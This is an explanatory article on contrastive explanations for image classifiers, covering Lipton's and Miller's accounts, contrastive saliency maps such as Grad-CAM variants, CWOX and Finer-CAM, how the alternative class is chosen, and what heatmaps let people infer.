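# Contrastive explanations of image classifiers: how they work and what people can infer from them

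## What it means to explain one class rather than another

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird or types of musical instrument. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and the rule they learn consists of millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build methods that give some account of what produced a prediction. Many of these methods explain why the classifier chose a class. A contrastive explanation is narrower and explains why it chose that class rather than a particular other one, such as cello rather than violin. Philosophers worked out this idea in the 1980s, well before anyone applied it to image classifiers.

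The predicted class is the one the classifier assigns to the image, and the alternative class is the one someone contrasts it with. Philosophers call the predicted class the fact and the alternative class the foil.

### From an image to a heatmap

A photograph enters the classifier as a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, a common design, small filters slide across the grid. Each filter produces a feature map, a new grid whose values are high where the filter's pattern occurs, and further filters then work on those maps. Early filters typically respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to larger arrangements such as the curve of a beak. The last layer holds one set of weights per class. It multiplies the final features by those weights and adds up the products, and the sum is the class's logit, a raw score that can take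 any value. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. With z for a logit and p for a probability:

p(crow) = exp(z(crow)) / (sum of exp(z) over all classes)

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph logits of 6 for crow, 4 for magpie and 0 for teapot. It predicts crow, since the probabilities are about 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the alternative class, here 6 − 4 = 2. The crow and magpie probabilities have the same denominator, so their ratio depends only on the margin and equals exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. A contrastive question is about this margin, while a plain question about the crow is only about the crow's score. Anything in the image that raises both logits by the same amount doesn't change the margin.

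A saliency map is a heatmap over the image that marks how much each region counted towards a score. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, is among the best-known ways of making one. For each feature map in the last convolutional layer, it computes the gradient of the chosen logit, which measures how much the logit would rise if the values in that map rose slightly. It averages the gradient over all positions to give each map a single weight. It then multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds up the results, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph. Warm colours mark where features that raise the logit are present. A Grad-CAM map for "crow" may well cover the beak, wings and feet along with the black plumage. The map can be correct about all of them, even though the beak, wings and feet also raised the magpie's logit.

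### Lipton's difference condition

The philosopher Peter Lipton held a causal view of explanation, which he sets out at the start of *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). On this view, explaining an event means giving its causes. But an event has many causes, and people accept only some of them as explanations. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may explain it by the drought, and a member of the World Health Organization by the government's failure to stock food. Both are causes, and neither person is wrong, because they are answering different questions. The peasant explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the WHO member explains why there is one in India rather than in other countries.

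Lipton's difference condition says that to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". The computer scientist Miller (2021) quotes and builds on this condition in *Contrastive explanation*. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains this difference if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it no longer explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis.

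Two rival accounts help show what the condition adds. Dennis Temple proposed that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", so that one explains P and then observes that P rules out Q. Lipton objects that a single answer would then serve for every foil that P excludes, whereas the reason why Johnson rather than Christie won a race may not explain why Johnson rather than Williams won it. Similarly, the features that distinguish a crow from a magpie are unlikely to distinguish it from a raven. David Lewis's account comes closer. It requires a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. But if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's requirement, even though it would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

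Lipton's own condition is hard to apply to a classifier's decision about a single photograph. It works well when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones, or two countries. It has trouble with the question of why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, because there is no second thermometer in which it fell. Similarly, when a classifier labels a photograph "crow" rather than "magpie", there is no actual event in which it labeled the same image "magpie". Lipton also left open what an explanation requires when there are several differences, some of which favor opposite outcomes, as is normal in a photograph.

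### Miller's review and his structural model

Tim Miller did the most to bring this literature into AI. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four findings from them. First, people seek explanations relative to a foil, which is often unspoken. Second, they select one or two causes and do not expect the full set. Third, they find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so telling someone that the classifier gave "crow" a probability of 0.88 does little to explain the result. Fourth, they explain as part of a conversation, taking into account what the other person already believes.

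To illustrate Lipton's position Miller uses a made-up system that sorts arthropods by the features in this table.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The animal's six legs are enough to explain why a system labeled an image a beetle instead of a spider, which has eight. A full explanation of the label would also have to cover the eyes, the wings and the lack of a stinger, because bees and flies have six legs too.

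The later paper turns this into a formal definition. It uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a function for each one that fixes its value from the others. Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair of settings of the same variables. The first setting is part of what caused the actual output. The second would be part of the cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. The two settings must not share any values. The hypothetical situation fills the gap in Lipton's condition by standing in for the missing second case. For a bee rather than a fly, the pairs are a stinger against no stinger and four wings against two. Six legs and five eyes are left out because both insects have them. These are causes of the system's output. A real animal is a bee because of its genes, which the model does not include.

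Miller distinguishes this kind of question from a bi-factual question, which asks why the classifier labeled one image "bee" and another "fly". The classifier actually produced both outputs, and the explainer can compare the two images directly, much as in the case of Smith and Jones.

His other example is a classifier that correctly labels a picture of a crow. A good conventional method would explain the label by highlighting the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. But someone who asks why the label was not "magpie" already knows the picture shows a bird, and magpies also have beaks and feet. The useful answer is that the bird in the picture lacks a magpie's white plumage.

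### Are contrastive questions easier?

Lipton and Miller both hold that a contrastive question is in general easier to answer than a plain one, because the explainer need not mention, or even know, what the two cases share. Miller points out that someone who knows only the number of wings can still explain why an animal was classified as a bee rather than a fly. Lipton adds that a complete explanation can be less useful than a contrastive one. A full list of the causes of black smoke from a car includes many that also make the car run normally, and an owner who removed one of those might stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

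A contrastive explanation is not always part of the ordinary one, as an example from the same paper shows. An ordinary explanation of why the mercury rose will cover why it rose rather than fell, but it will probably assume that the glass held, so it will not explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass. The same applies to classifiers. A complete account of the "crow" logit includes the weights for "crow" but not those for "magpie", and without the "magpie" weights there is no way to tell which features made the difference between the two classes.

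Miller proves that a contrastive cause of P rather than Q picks out the same variables as a plain cause of P if P and Q are assumed to be the only possible outcomes. The softmax function behaves in a similar way. When crow and magpie are the only classes left, the probability of "crow" is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)), so asking why the classifier chose "crow" is equivalent to asking why it chose "crow" rather than "magpie".

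A contrastive explanation saves little computation, because the program needs two logits instead of one and already has access to every number in the network. It can give the reader less to take in, but this depends on the foil. Lipton required the fact and the foil to have largely similar histories. A crow and a teapot differ in nearly every respect, so contrasting them does not shorten the explanation. Somebody must also supply the foil. Miller concedes that people often leave it unspoken and that it may be hard to elicit, and how a method picks one is a separate problem. Miller also suggests that lay people will find contrastive explanations more intuitive, but he infers this from how people explain things to each other, and only experiments with readers of such explanations can settle it.

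The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some why-questions ask about a plain fact, with no implicit contrast. People ask these out of curiosity, to see how something fits into the world, and a good answer traces an unbroken causal chain. People tend to ask contrastive questions when they expected something else. Someone who wants to know what a classifier responds to in crows is generally asking about a plain fact, and a comparison with magpies would leave most of the question unanswered.

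### Which question a heatmap answers

A saliency map does not show which question it is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this has led to confusion among users and in the evaluation of methods, and it sorts the possible questions along two axes. The first is the reference frame, which separates pointwise from contrastive explanations. A pointwise explanation answers "why husky?" without naming an alternative, while a contrastive explanation answers "why husky and not shih-tzu?". Grad-CAM as described above gives pointwise explanations.

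The second axis is granularity, or whether the question is about a single class or a group of classes. "Why husky?" is about one class, and a good answer would point to the distinctive fur pattern or the blue eyes. "Why dog?" is about a group, and a good answer would point to features that dogs share. The axes can be combined, and the two sides of a contrast can differ in granularity, as in "why husky and not other dogs?", which compares one class with a group. Elisha and colleagues derive their groups from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy of kinds. An ordinary classifier has no logit for a group, so a method has to compute the group's score from the scores of its members.

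The same heatmap can be right for one question and wrong for another. Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the image is a dog rather than a cat. A viewer who sees the fur highlighted cannot tell which comparison it matters for unless the map is labelled with the question it is meant to address. The taxonomy also affects how to test a map's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the classifier computed, and the paper proposes new metrics for this. Its claim that users rarely ask only "why this class?" is less secure. The paper relies on Miller's review for its account of how people explain things, and Van Bouwel and Weber's objection applies here too.

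### Three answers to one question

Even after someone has fixed both classes, "why crow rather than magpie?" has three different answers, and people easily take one for another.

One can point to evidence in the photograph that favours the predicted class over the alternative, such as the black belly and the fairly short tail. A heatmap of this evidence is called a contrastive saliency map. The beak and feet should be faint on it because they support both classes about equally.

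An explanation can instead cite what the photograph lacks, such as a white belly or a white patch on the bird's shoulder. An absent feature whose addition would change the predicted class is called a pertinent negative. Explanations of this type face a difficulty, which *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* illustrates with a carton of milk that went off because Clover did not put it back in the fridge. The Queen did not put it back either, and the milk would have kept if she had, but nobody accepts her failure as the explanation. A photograph of a crow likewise lacks a red breast, a saddle and countless other things. Naming the magpie as the alternative shortens the list considerably, because only the absence of things that would count towards "magpie" is then relevant.

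One can also change the photograph until the classifier gives it the alternative class. The resulting visual counterfactual shows the same bird on the same lawn, but with a white shoulder patch, and the classifier now labels it "magpie". Miller complains that most work on "why not?" questions stops at a counterfactual of some kind and never states the difference between the fact and the foil. Viewers who receive only the altered photograph have to find that difference themselves.

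The arthropod table shows that changing one difference between two classes may not be enough to change the label from one to the other. "It has four wings instead of two" is a satisfactory reason why an animal is a bee rather than a fly. But an animal with two wings and a stinger matches no row of the table, so Miller's system labels it "unknown". Getting "fly" also requires removing the stinger. With photographs, a difference and a sufficient change can diverge further. The invented numbers below are for a photograph with a margin of 2 in favour of "crow"; a negative margin means that "magpie" has the higher score.

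| Part of the photograph | Contribution to the margin | Edit | Margin after this edit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black belly | +1.3 | turn it white | −0.6 |
| Short tail | +1.0 | lengthen it | +0.6 |
| Plain black shoulder | 0 | add a white patch | −0.5 |
| Lawn behind the bird | −0.3 | replace it with bare soil | +2.3 |

A contrastive saliency map of this photograph would be brightest on the belly, bright on the tail and blank on the shoulder. Yet the white shoulder patch is a pertinent negative, because adding it is enough to change the prediction to "magpie". A method that looks for a small alteration might add only that patch, and its viewers would not learn that the belly mattered more than any other part of the original picture. Someone who read the saliency map as a list of things to change could start with the tail, and the classifier would still predict "crow".

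## Choosing the alternative class

The black belly and the short tail explain why the classifier chose "crow" rather than "magpie". For the same photograph and prediction, the beak and feet are the main reasons it chose "crow" rather than "teapot". The table below, again with invented numbers, splits the logits from the earlier example (6 for crow, 4 for magpie and 0 for teapot) into the contributions from each part of the photograph. It omits the shoulder, which contributes nothing.

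| Part of the photograph | Crow logit | Magpie logit | Teapot logit | Crow rather than magpie | Crow rather than teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak and feet | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0 | +2.8 |
| Black belly | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Short tail | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Lawn | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Total | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0 | +2.0 | +6.0 |

The lawn even changes sides. It counts against "crow" when the alternative is "magpie" and in favour of "crow" when the alternative is "teapot".

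Trained classifiers show the same effect. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) studied a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They extracted ten concepts, which are recurring patterns in the network's internal activity, from images of beagles. They then measured how far each concept moved the margin between "beagle" and another breed. When the alternative was the English foxhound, which the network often confuses with the beagle, several important concepts raised the logits of both breeds, so their effects on the margin partly cancelled out. One concept favoured the foxhound, although an ordinary importance ranking would list it as relevant to beagles. When the alternative was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often, more of the ten concepts clearly favoured the beagle.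 The closer alternative left fewer concepts to cite, as one would expect from Lipton's requirement that fact and foil have similar histories, but the comparison covers only two pairs of breeds.

### Who or what picks the alternative

A method can contrast the predicted class with all the others at once. One version, which Wang and Wang (2022) call mean contrast in *Why Not Other Classes?*, subtracts each region's average contribution to the other classes from its contribution to the predicted class. For the crow's beak and feet this gives 3.0 − (3.0 + 0.2)/2 = 1.4, which matches neither the contrast with the magpie (0) nor the contrast with the teapot (2.8). With many classes, the subtraction changes little. On a classifier of 200 bird species, mean contrast produced almost the same heatmaps as ordinary Grad-CAM, because the positive and negative contributions to the other 199 species largely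 cancelled out. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the comparison in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* and found the same. Mean contrast is meant for someone who has no particular alternative in mind and wants to know what sets crows apart from every other class, but in practice that person gets something close to a pointwise explanation.

*CASE* (2025), which presents a method for making saliency maps, limits the alternatives to the few classes that the classifier most often confuses with the predicted one. The method finds them in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often images of each class receive each label. Because the list is the same for every photograph of a crow, it suits questions about crows in general better than questions about one unusual photograph.

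Other methods allow the alternative to be any other class. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), for example, defines a contrastive explanation as a set of features that is enough, if changed, to change the prediction, and that contains no unnecessary features. This suits someone who only wants to know what the prediction depends on. But someone who wants to know why the model predicted "crow" rather than "magpie" may learn only what would change the prediction to "raven".

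The runner-up, the class with the second-highest score, is a more specific choice. Choosing it assumes that this is the class people wonder about. Wang and Wang defend this assumption with the example of a food classifier. They say people usually want to know why a picture of apple pie wasn't labelled bread pudding, not why it wasn't labelled Greek salad. That is plausible, but they don't test it. For their heatmaps, they also selected images where the runner-up had a probability above 0.1, so the top class was always below 0.9. When the top class has a probability close to 1, the runner-up may be a class that no person would consider.

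Contrasting with the runner-up also discards every class below second place. The heatmaps for the top two classes are then exact inverses of each other, since whatever raises crow over magpie lowers magpie over crow by the same amount. In one of Wang and Wang's photographs the most probable class was the groove-billed ani, a black bird of the cuckoo family. The bird's head counted towards "ani" but even more towards the third class, "shiny cowbird", and the contrast with the runner-up missed this. Their own proposal is to subtract a weighted average of all the other classes, where the weight of class s is

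weight(s) = exp(z(s)) / (sum of exp(z) over all classes except the predicted one)

For the crow, this weighting gives the magpie 0.98 and the teapot 0.02, so the result is nearly the same as a contrast with the magpie alone. When there are three or four strong candidates, the weighted contrast takes all of them into account. The weights still come from the classifier's scores, not from anything the person has said.

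Users can also name the class themselves, as in *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020). This assumes that they have a definite alternative in mind and can find it on the classifier's list, as might a doctor who suspects a different kind of lesion from the one the classifier reports, or a student who has just given a wrong answer. In the paper's automatic tests, Wang and Vasconcelos simulated the users' choices. They assumed that beginners pick an alternative more or less at random, so they drew a random class for them. They assumed that experts pick a class similar to the true one, and for them they used the prediction of AlexNet, an older and smaller network.

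The substitution affected the results. Precision is the share of the bird parts inside the highlighted regions that really differ between the two species. With one of the two networks tested, it was 0.84 for the random alternatives and 0.64 for AlexNet's. Similar species are harder to tell apart, so a method tested only on random alternatives will look better than it would with expert users.

Using a weaker model's guess as a general way to choose the alternative class assumes that people make the same mistakes as a weak network. The paper does not check this, and the method gives no alternative when the two networks agree. Another option is to use a model of earlier human answers to predict the answer a person would probably give. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) does this for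 exercise advice. This method requires a record of such answers and assumes that the person asking thinks much as most people do.

### Contrasting groups before classes

Choosing an alternative from a ranked list is a problem when a photograph contains several objects, because the highest-ranked alternative may describe a different object. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, show a picture with a cello on the right and another stringed instrument on the left. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, gives "cello" a probability of 0.839, "acoustic guitar" 0.081, "banjo" 0.036, "violin" 0.021 and "electric guitar" 0.008. Contrasting "cello" with the runner-up, "acoustic guitar", would mostly explain why the network named one object in the picture and not the other. The rival label for the cello itself is "violin",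 which ranks fourth. Wang and Wang's weighting would not help much, because it would give the violin about 13% of the weight and the two guitars and the banjo about 78% between them.

Xie and colleagues built contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX) for such cases. It first identifies which classes the classifier tends to confuse. They had tried grouping classes whose ordinary heatmaps overlap, but found no overlap threshold that worked in every case, so they used the classifier's outputs instead. If the classifier often gives high probabilities to both hare and wood rabbit on the same images, it evidently has trouble telling them apart.

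Xie and colleagues do this preparation once for each classifier. They run the classifier on a large set of images, typically its training images, and record the top classes for each image. They treat each record as a short document whose words are class names, so the cello picture becomes a document of five words. They then group words that tend to occur in the same documents, using hierarchical latent tree analysis, a technique for finding topics in collections of text.

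The technique builds a tree whose leaves are the class names, each either present in a document or absent from it. Above the leaves are latent (unobserved) variables, which the technique adds to account for names that often appear together. One joins "hare" and "wood rabbit", and another joins "electric guitar", "acoustic guitar" and "banjo". Variables on the next level join these groups into larger ones. The technique looks for the tree that scores best on a criterion that rewards fit to the documents and penalises complexity.

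To explain a new image, CWOX takes the classifier's top classes, such as the top five, and keeps only the part of the tree that contains them. It then cuts this subtree at the lowest level of latent variables to group the classes. The cello picture yields two groups, one of cello and violin and one of acoustic guitar, banjo and electric guitar.

The heatmaps come in two stages. In the first, CWOX contrasts each group with all the others, which requires a score for a whole group. It computes the logit of a group as

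z(group) = log(sum of exp(z) over the classes in the group)

With this definition, the probability of a group is the sum of its members' probabilities, which is 0.860 for cello and violin and 0.125 for the other three. Any method that makes a saliency map from a logit or a probability, such as Grad-CAM, can therefore make one for a group. CWOX subtracts the map for all the other groups from the map for this one and sets negative values to zero. In the second stage, it does the same within each group, subtracting the map for "violin" from the map for "cello" and vice versa. It keeps only the regions that supported the group in the first stage.

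For the cello picture, the first stage separates the two sides of the photograph. In the second stage, the bottom of the instrument's body supports "cello" over "violin", and the middle section of the strings supports "violin" over "cello". Xie and colleagues consider this sensible because cellos have large bodies and the strings look much alike on both instruments. This is their interpretation, since the heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not whether size, shape or something else about the region made the difference. The two-stage heatmaps did better than the alternatives tested, both on the paper's own measures of faithfulness and in a study with students.

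The tree can group classes that are far apart in WordNet but look alike to the network, such as "screwdriver" and "syringe". Xie and colleagues show two photographs of screwdrivers. GoogleNet, another convolutional network, gives the first a probability of 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe", but gets the second wrong, with 0.50 for "syringe" and 0.38 for "screwdriver". The ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the two classes are almost identical, so they don't explain the confusion. The contrastive maps highlight the handle for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe". WordNet groups like those of Elisha and colleagues suit a person who is thinking in kinds of animal or object, but a method that looked for alternatives only among related kinds of tool would never offer "syringe".

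Classes can also end up in the same group because they often appear in the same photographs. The tree joins "mouse" and "computer keyboard", for example, which look nothing alike. Xie and colleagues treat the pair as one composite object with two competing labels. The second stage then highlights the keyboard for one label and the mouse for the other, so it shows where each object is rather than how the network tells them apart. CWOX also still takes its alternatives from the classifier's top classes, on the assumption that those are the classes the person wants to understand. Someone who wonders why the cello was not labelled a harp gets no answer if "harp" is not among them.

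### What people read into a bare "why?"

Several of these choices rest on the idea that the natural alternative is the most similar one. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested this and other ideas, though not with images. They recruited about 200 people and wrote 15 vignettes, three versions each of five everyday scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The versions differ in who wants cooler air, whether the air conditioning would work better, and whether it is hotter inside or outside.

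About 50 participants chose which of three questions the questioner meant: why Sally, rather than Frank, opened the window, why she opened it instead of leaving it shut, or why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning. Three other groups of about the same size read the same vignettes, and each answered a different question about the corresponding events. The first group, which did not know what Sally had done, said what could happen next. The second said which event was closest to what happened, and the third said what could have happened instead.

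The researchers compared the percentage of people in each group who picked each of the 45 options. The alternatives that people read into the question correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (r = .82), and less strongly with judgments of similarity (r = .62) and prior expectation (r = .58). When a single regression included all three, similarity added nothing detectable (coefficient 0.10, 95% interval −0.16 to 0.36), while the coefficient for what could have happened instead was 1.16. However, the three kinds of judgment were strongly correlated with each other, so the regression cannot fully separate their effects. The question "What do you think could have happened instead?" also comes close to asking for the foil outright, which may have raised its correlation.

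The result gives designers a reason to doubt the rule "choose the most similar class", but it doesn't refute it. The vignettes concern people's actions, and similarity between actions differs from visual similarity between a crow and a raven. Participants also chose among three given options, one of which was sometimes that the action didn't happen, whereas an ImageNet classifier has 999 alternatives. For photographs, the two standards will often lead to the same choice, because a bird that could have been a raven usually looks like one. They can lead to different choices when the person knows something the photograph doesn't show. For example, a birdwatcher who took the picture in a place without ravens may not consider "raven" a sensible output, however similar the two birds look.

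### When the system's alternative is not the user's

Besch and Gerstenberg open with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when asked why he robbed banks, replied that this was where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. A classifier's explanation can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a user thinks that the bird in a photograph is a raven, but the system contrasts "crow" with "magpie" and doesn't label the heatmap with the alternative class. The heatmap highlights the black belly, which distinguishes crows from magpies. Ravens also have black bellies, but the user may conclude that the classifier uses the belly to tell crows from ravens.

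Such mismatches are more likely when the classifier is confidently wrong. Someone who sees the second screwdriver labelled "syringe" will ask why it wasn't labelled "screwdriver", which happens to be the runner-up. If the network had been nearly certain of "syringe", "screwdriver" might have been far down the list, and a method that relies on the top classes would have contrasted "syringe" with some other class. Yet people have good reason to ask for an explanation when a classifier makes a confident mistake.

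A system could try to infer the alternative from the conversation. In a second experiment, Besch and Gerstenberg gave the vignettes to four language models, all released by 2025. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched that of the human participants in 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2's in 10, and those of two smaller models in 6 and 5. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbots may need the user to state the foil.

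If nobody states the alternative class, the system can cover every possible one. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) takes this approach for software agents that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. The answer includes every factor that would explain the action against at least one valid foil, meaning an action that the agent could have taken at the same point but did not. This works if the agent had few actions available. For the crow, an answer that covered both the magpie and the teapot would include every row of the table above and lose the advantage of a contrast. Limiting the answer to classes that the classifier often confuses with "crow" would keep it shorter but might leave out the user's alternative.

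Asking the user for the alternative avoids guesswork, but the alternative must be one of the classifier's classes. If the user thinks the bird is a jackdaw and the classifier has no jackdaw class, there is no jackdaw logit and therefore no margin to explain. The classifier could not have output "jackdaw" for any photograph, and a heatmap contrasting "crow" with the nearest available class would hide that.

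## Heatmaps of what favours one class over another

A contrastive saliency map divides the margin between two classes among the parts of the photograph. Suppose a classifier responds to four features in a photograph of a cello: the strings, the lower half of the body, the neck and the floor spike (the metal pin the instrument stands on). Each feature has its own place in the photograph and the value 1, so it adds its weight for a class, shown in the table, to that class's logit.

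| Feature | Cello logit | Violin logit | Banjo logit | Cello rather than violin | Cello rather than banjo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Lower body | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | +2 |
| Neck | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Floor spike | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 | +2 | +4 |

A pointwise map for "cello" is brightest on the strings, which supply half of the logit. The strings disappear from the map that contrasts "cello" with "violin", because they add 3 to both logits, and the lower body is brightest instead. On the map that contrasts "cello" with "banjo", the strings and the lower body are equally bright. The neck appears as evidence for "cello" on the pointwise map, but it adds more to the "violin" logit and so favours "violin" over "cello".

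A real network computes its features through many highly nonlinear layers, but Wang and Wang point out that the classes share all of these layers and differ only in the final weighted sum. Similar classes can have very similar weights in that sum. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a blue grosbeak for which the Grad-CAM maps for "blue grosbeak" and "grandala", another blue bird, are nearly identical. The blue body raises both logits, and neither map highlights the wings, which distinguish the two species.

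### Evidence for one class and evidence against the other

The floor spike favours "cello" over "violin" only by lowering the violin logit, whereas the lower body mainly raises the cello logit. The difference map shows both in the same colour, at +1 and +1.5. Someone who sees the spike highlighted may conclude that the classifier recognises cellos by their spikes, but the spike leaves the cello logit unchanged and makes no difference when "cello" is compared with "banjo". Even a feature that lowers both logits can appear as evidence for the predicted class. If a reflection on the varnish lowered the cello logit by 1 and the violin logit by 2, the map would show it as +1 for "cello".

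Printing both logit contributions beside the map is less of a remedy than it seems, as an argument by Wang and Wang about linear classifiers shows. Raising a feature's weight by the same amount for every class changes all the logits equally, so no margin or probability changes for any image. For example, raising the spike's weights by 1 turns them from 0, −1 and 0 into 1, 0 and 1. The spike now appears to support "cello" and to be neutral about "violin", though the classifier's probabilities are the same as before. Wang and Wang use this to object to pointwise maps, because such a change can raise or lower their values arbitrarily without affecting the difference between two classes.

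The same argument limits what people can infer from the distinction between supporting "cello" and counting against "violin", because two classifiers that behave identically can differ on it. But a comparison with a third class stays the same after the change. The lower body favours "cello" over both "violin" and "banjo". The spike favours "cello" and "banjo" over "violin" by the same amount, so it doesn't separate "cello" from "banjo". In that sense the spike is evidence against "violin", but finding this out takes at least two contrastive maps.

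### The gradient of a probability is already a contrast

Many saliency methods can explain either a class's logit or its probability, and the two give different kinds of map. With z for logits and p for probabilities, as before, the softmax formula gives for any class t:

log p(t) = z(t) − log(sum of exp(z) over all classes)

Now take the gradient of both sides. On the left this is grad p(t) divided by p(t). On the right, the gradient of the second term is an average of all the logit gradients, in which each class has its own probability as its weight:

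grad p(t) / p(t) = grad z(t) − (sum over all classes c of p(c) × grad z(c))

The probabilities add up to 1, so grad z(t) equals the sum over all classes of p(c) × grad z(t). Put that in its place and drop the term for t itself, which is zero:

grad p(t) = p(t) × (sum over the other classes c of p(c) × (grad z(t) − grad z(c)))

Each remaining term in the sum contrasts t with one other class, and more probable classes get more weight. The cello photograph has probabilities of 0.867 for "cello", 0.117 for "violin" and 0.016 for "banjo". The gradient of the cello probability is therefore 0.028 for the strings, 0.180 for the lower body, −0.051 for the neck and 0.102 for the spike. This pattern is close to the contrast with "violin", except for the small value for the strings, which comes from "banjo". Like any gradient, it describes the effect of small changes, not of removing a whole part. Removing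 the lower body would cut the cello probability by 0.29, to 0.574.

The weights in this sum are proportional to those in Wang and Wang's weighted contrast, which subtracts an average of all the other classes. Their paper's central result is that the weighted contrast is the same map as the one produced by explaining the probability instead of the logit. This holds for gradient methods and several others, including Grad-CAM without its final removal of negative values. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, however many classes there are.

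Wang and Wang illustrate the difference with a photograph of a black-footed albatross, to which their network gave a probability of 0.731 for "northern fulmar" and 0.221 for the correct species. They blurred the regions that Grad-CAM marked as counting against "albatross", which should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell to 0.013. It rose to 0.835 when they instead chose the regions from the map of the probability.

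They also warn that users mix the two up. Classifiers written in PyTorch, a common software library, usually output logits and leave the softmax to a later step. Popular explanation tools therefore often explain logits, even with methods designed for probabilities. If two people apply a method of the same name to the same classifier, one can get a pointwise map and the other a contrastive one.

Eriksson and colleagues rebuilt the main experiments with their own code. The published instructions contained a faulty equation and gave the limit on pixel changes as 0.001, when Wang and Wang had used 0.003. After correcting both errors, Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the numerical results. In one test on 200 bird species, they kept only the regions that favoured the runner-up class and blurred the rest. The runner-up's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461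 with ordinary Grad-CAM maps, and to 0.759 with maps of the probability. They consider this unsurprising, because a map computed from the probability should do well on a measure of the probability. Others had explained probabilities before, they note, and they think Wang and Wang's paper is valuable because it shows what such explanations mean.

The reproduced heatmaps had much larger negative areas than those in Wang and Wang's paper, which didn't describe how its heatmaps were drawn. With FullGrad, another saliency method, the contrastive map was negative everywhere until it was rescaled. So the amount of red or blue on such a map may depend as much on how the map is drawn as on the classifier, and the point where the colour changes isn't necessarily a true zero.

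Both teams mostly tested photographs whose top two classes had similar probabilities. Where the runner-up's probability was below 0.1, Eriksson and colleagues found that the positive regions of the contrastive and ordinary maps worked equally well: keeping them gave the top class a probability of 0.979 with the contrastive map and 0.981 with the ordinary one. The contrast fades because a distant runner-up is often barely ahead of the third and fourth classes. The formula's weights then spread over many classes whose contributions cancel out, leaving little except the predicted class's own map. Eriksson and colleagues also observed that gradients tend to be larger for classes with larger logits, which makes that map dominate even more. The whole gradient also shrinks as the top probability nears 1, but by the same factor everywhere, so a rescaled heatmap looks no different.

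All of this concerns convolutional networks, in which a position in the last feature maps corresponds roughly to a position in the image. Vision transformers divide the image into square patches and share information between all of them, so this correspondence can break down late in the network. When Eriksson and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a transformer that classifies food, most of the maps were unrelated to the image, with or without the contrast. A technique that traces the exchanges between patches back to the input worked better. On a plate with noodles and rice, it marked the noodles for "pad thai" and the rice for the rice dish, and the contrastive version was more detailed. In a photograph with one dominant class, the contrastive and non-contrastive versions were again much the same.

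### Subtracting one class from another

The most direct construction is to take Grad-CAM and replace the logit with a difference of logits. Finer-CAM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, does this with an adjustable strength:

target = z(predicted class) − strength × z(alternative class)

At strength 0 the result is ordinary Grad-CAM, and at strength 1 it explains the margin. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 unless they state otherwise, and average the result over three similar classes. They see the strength as a way for the user to move from the object's outline to its fine details.

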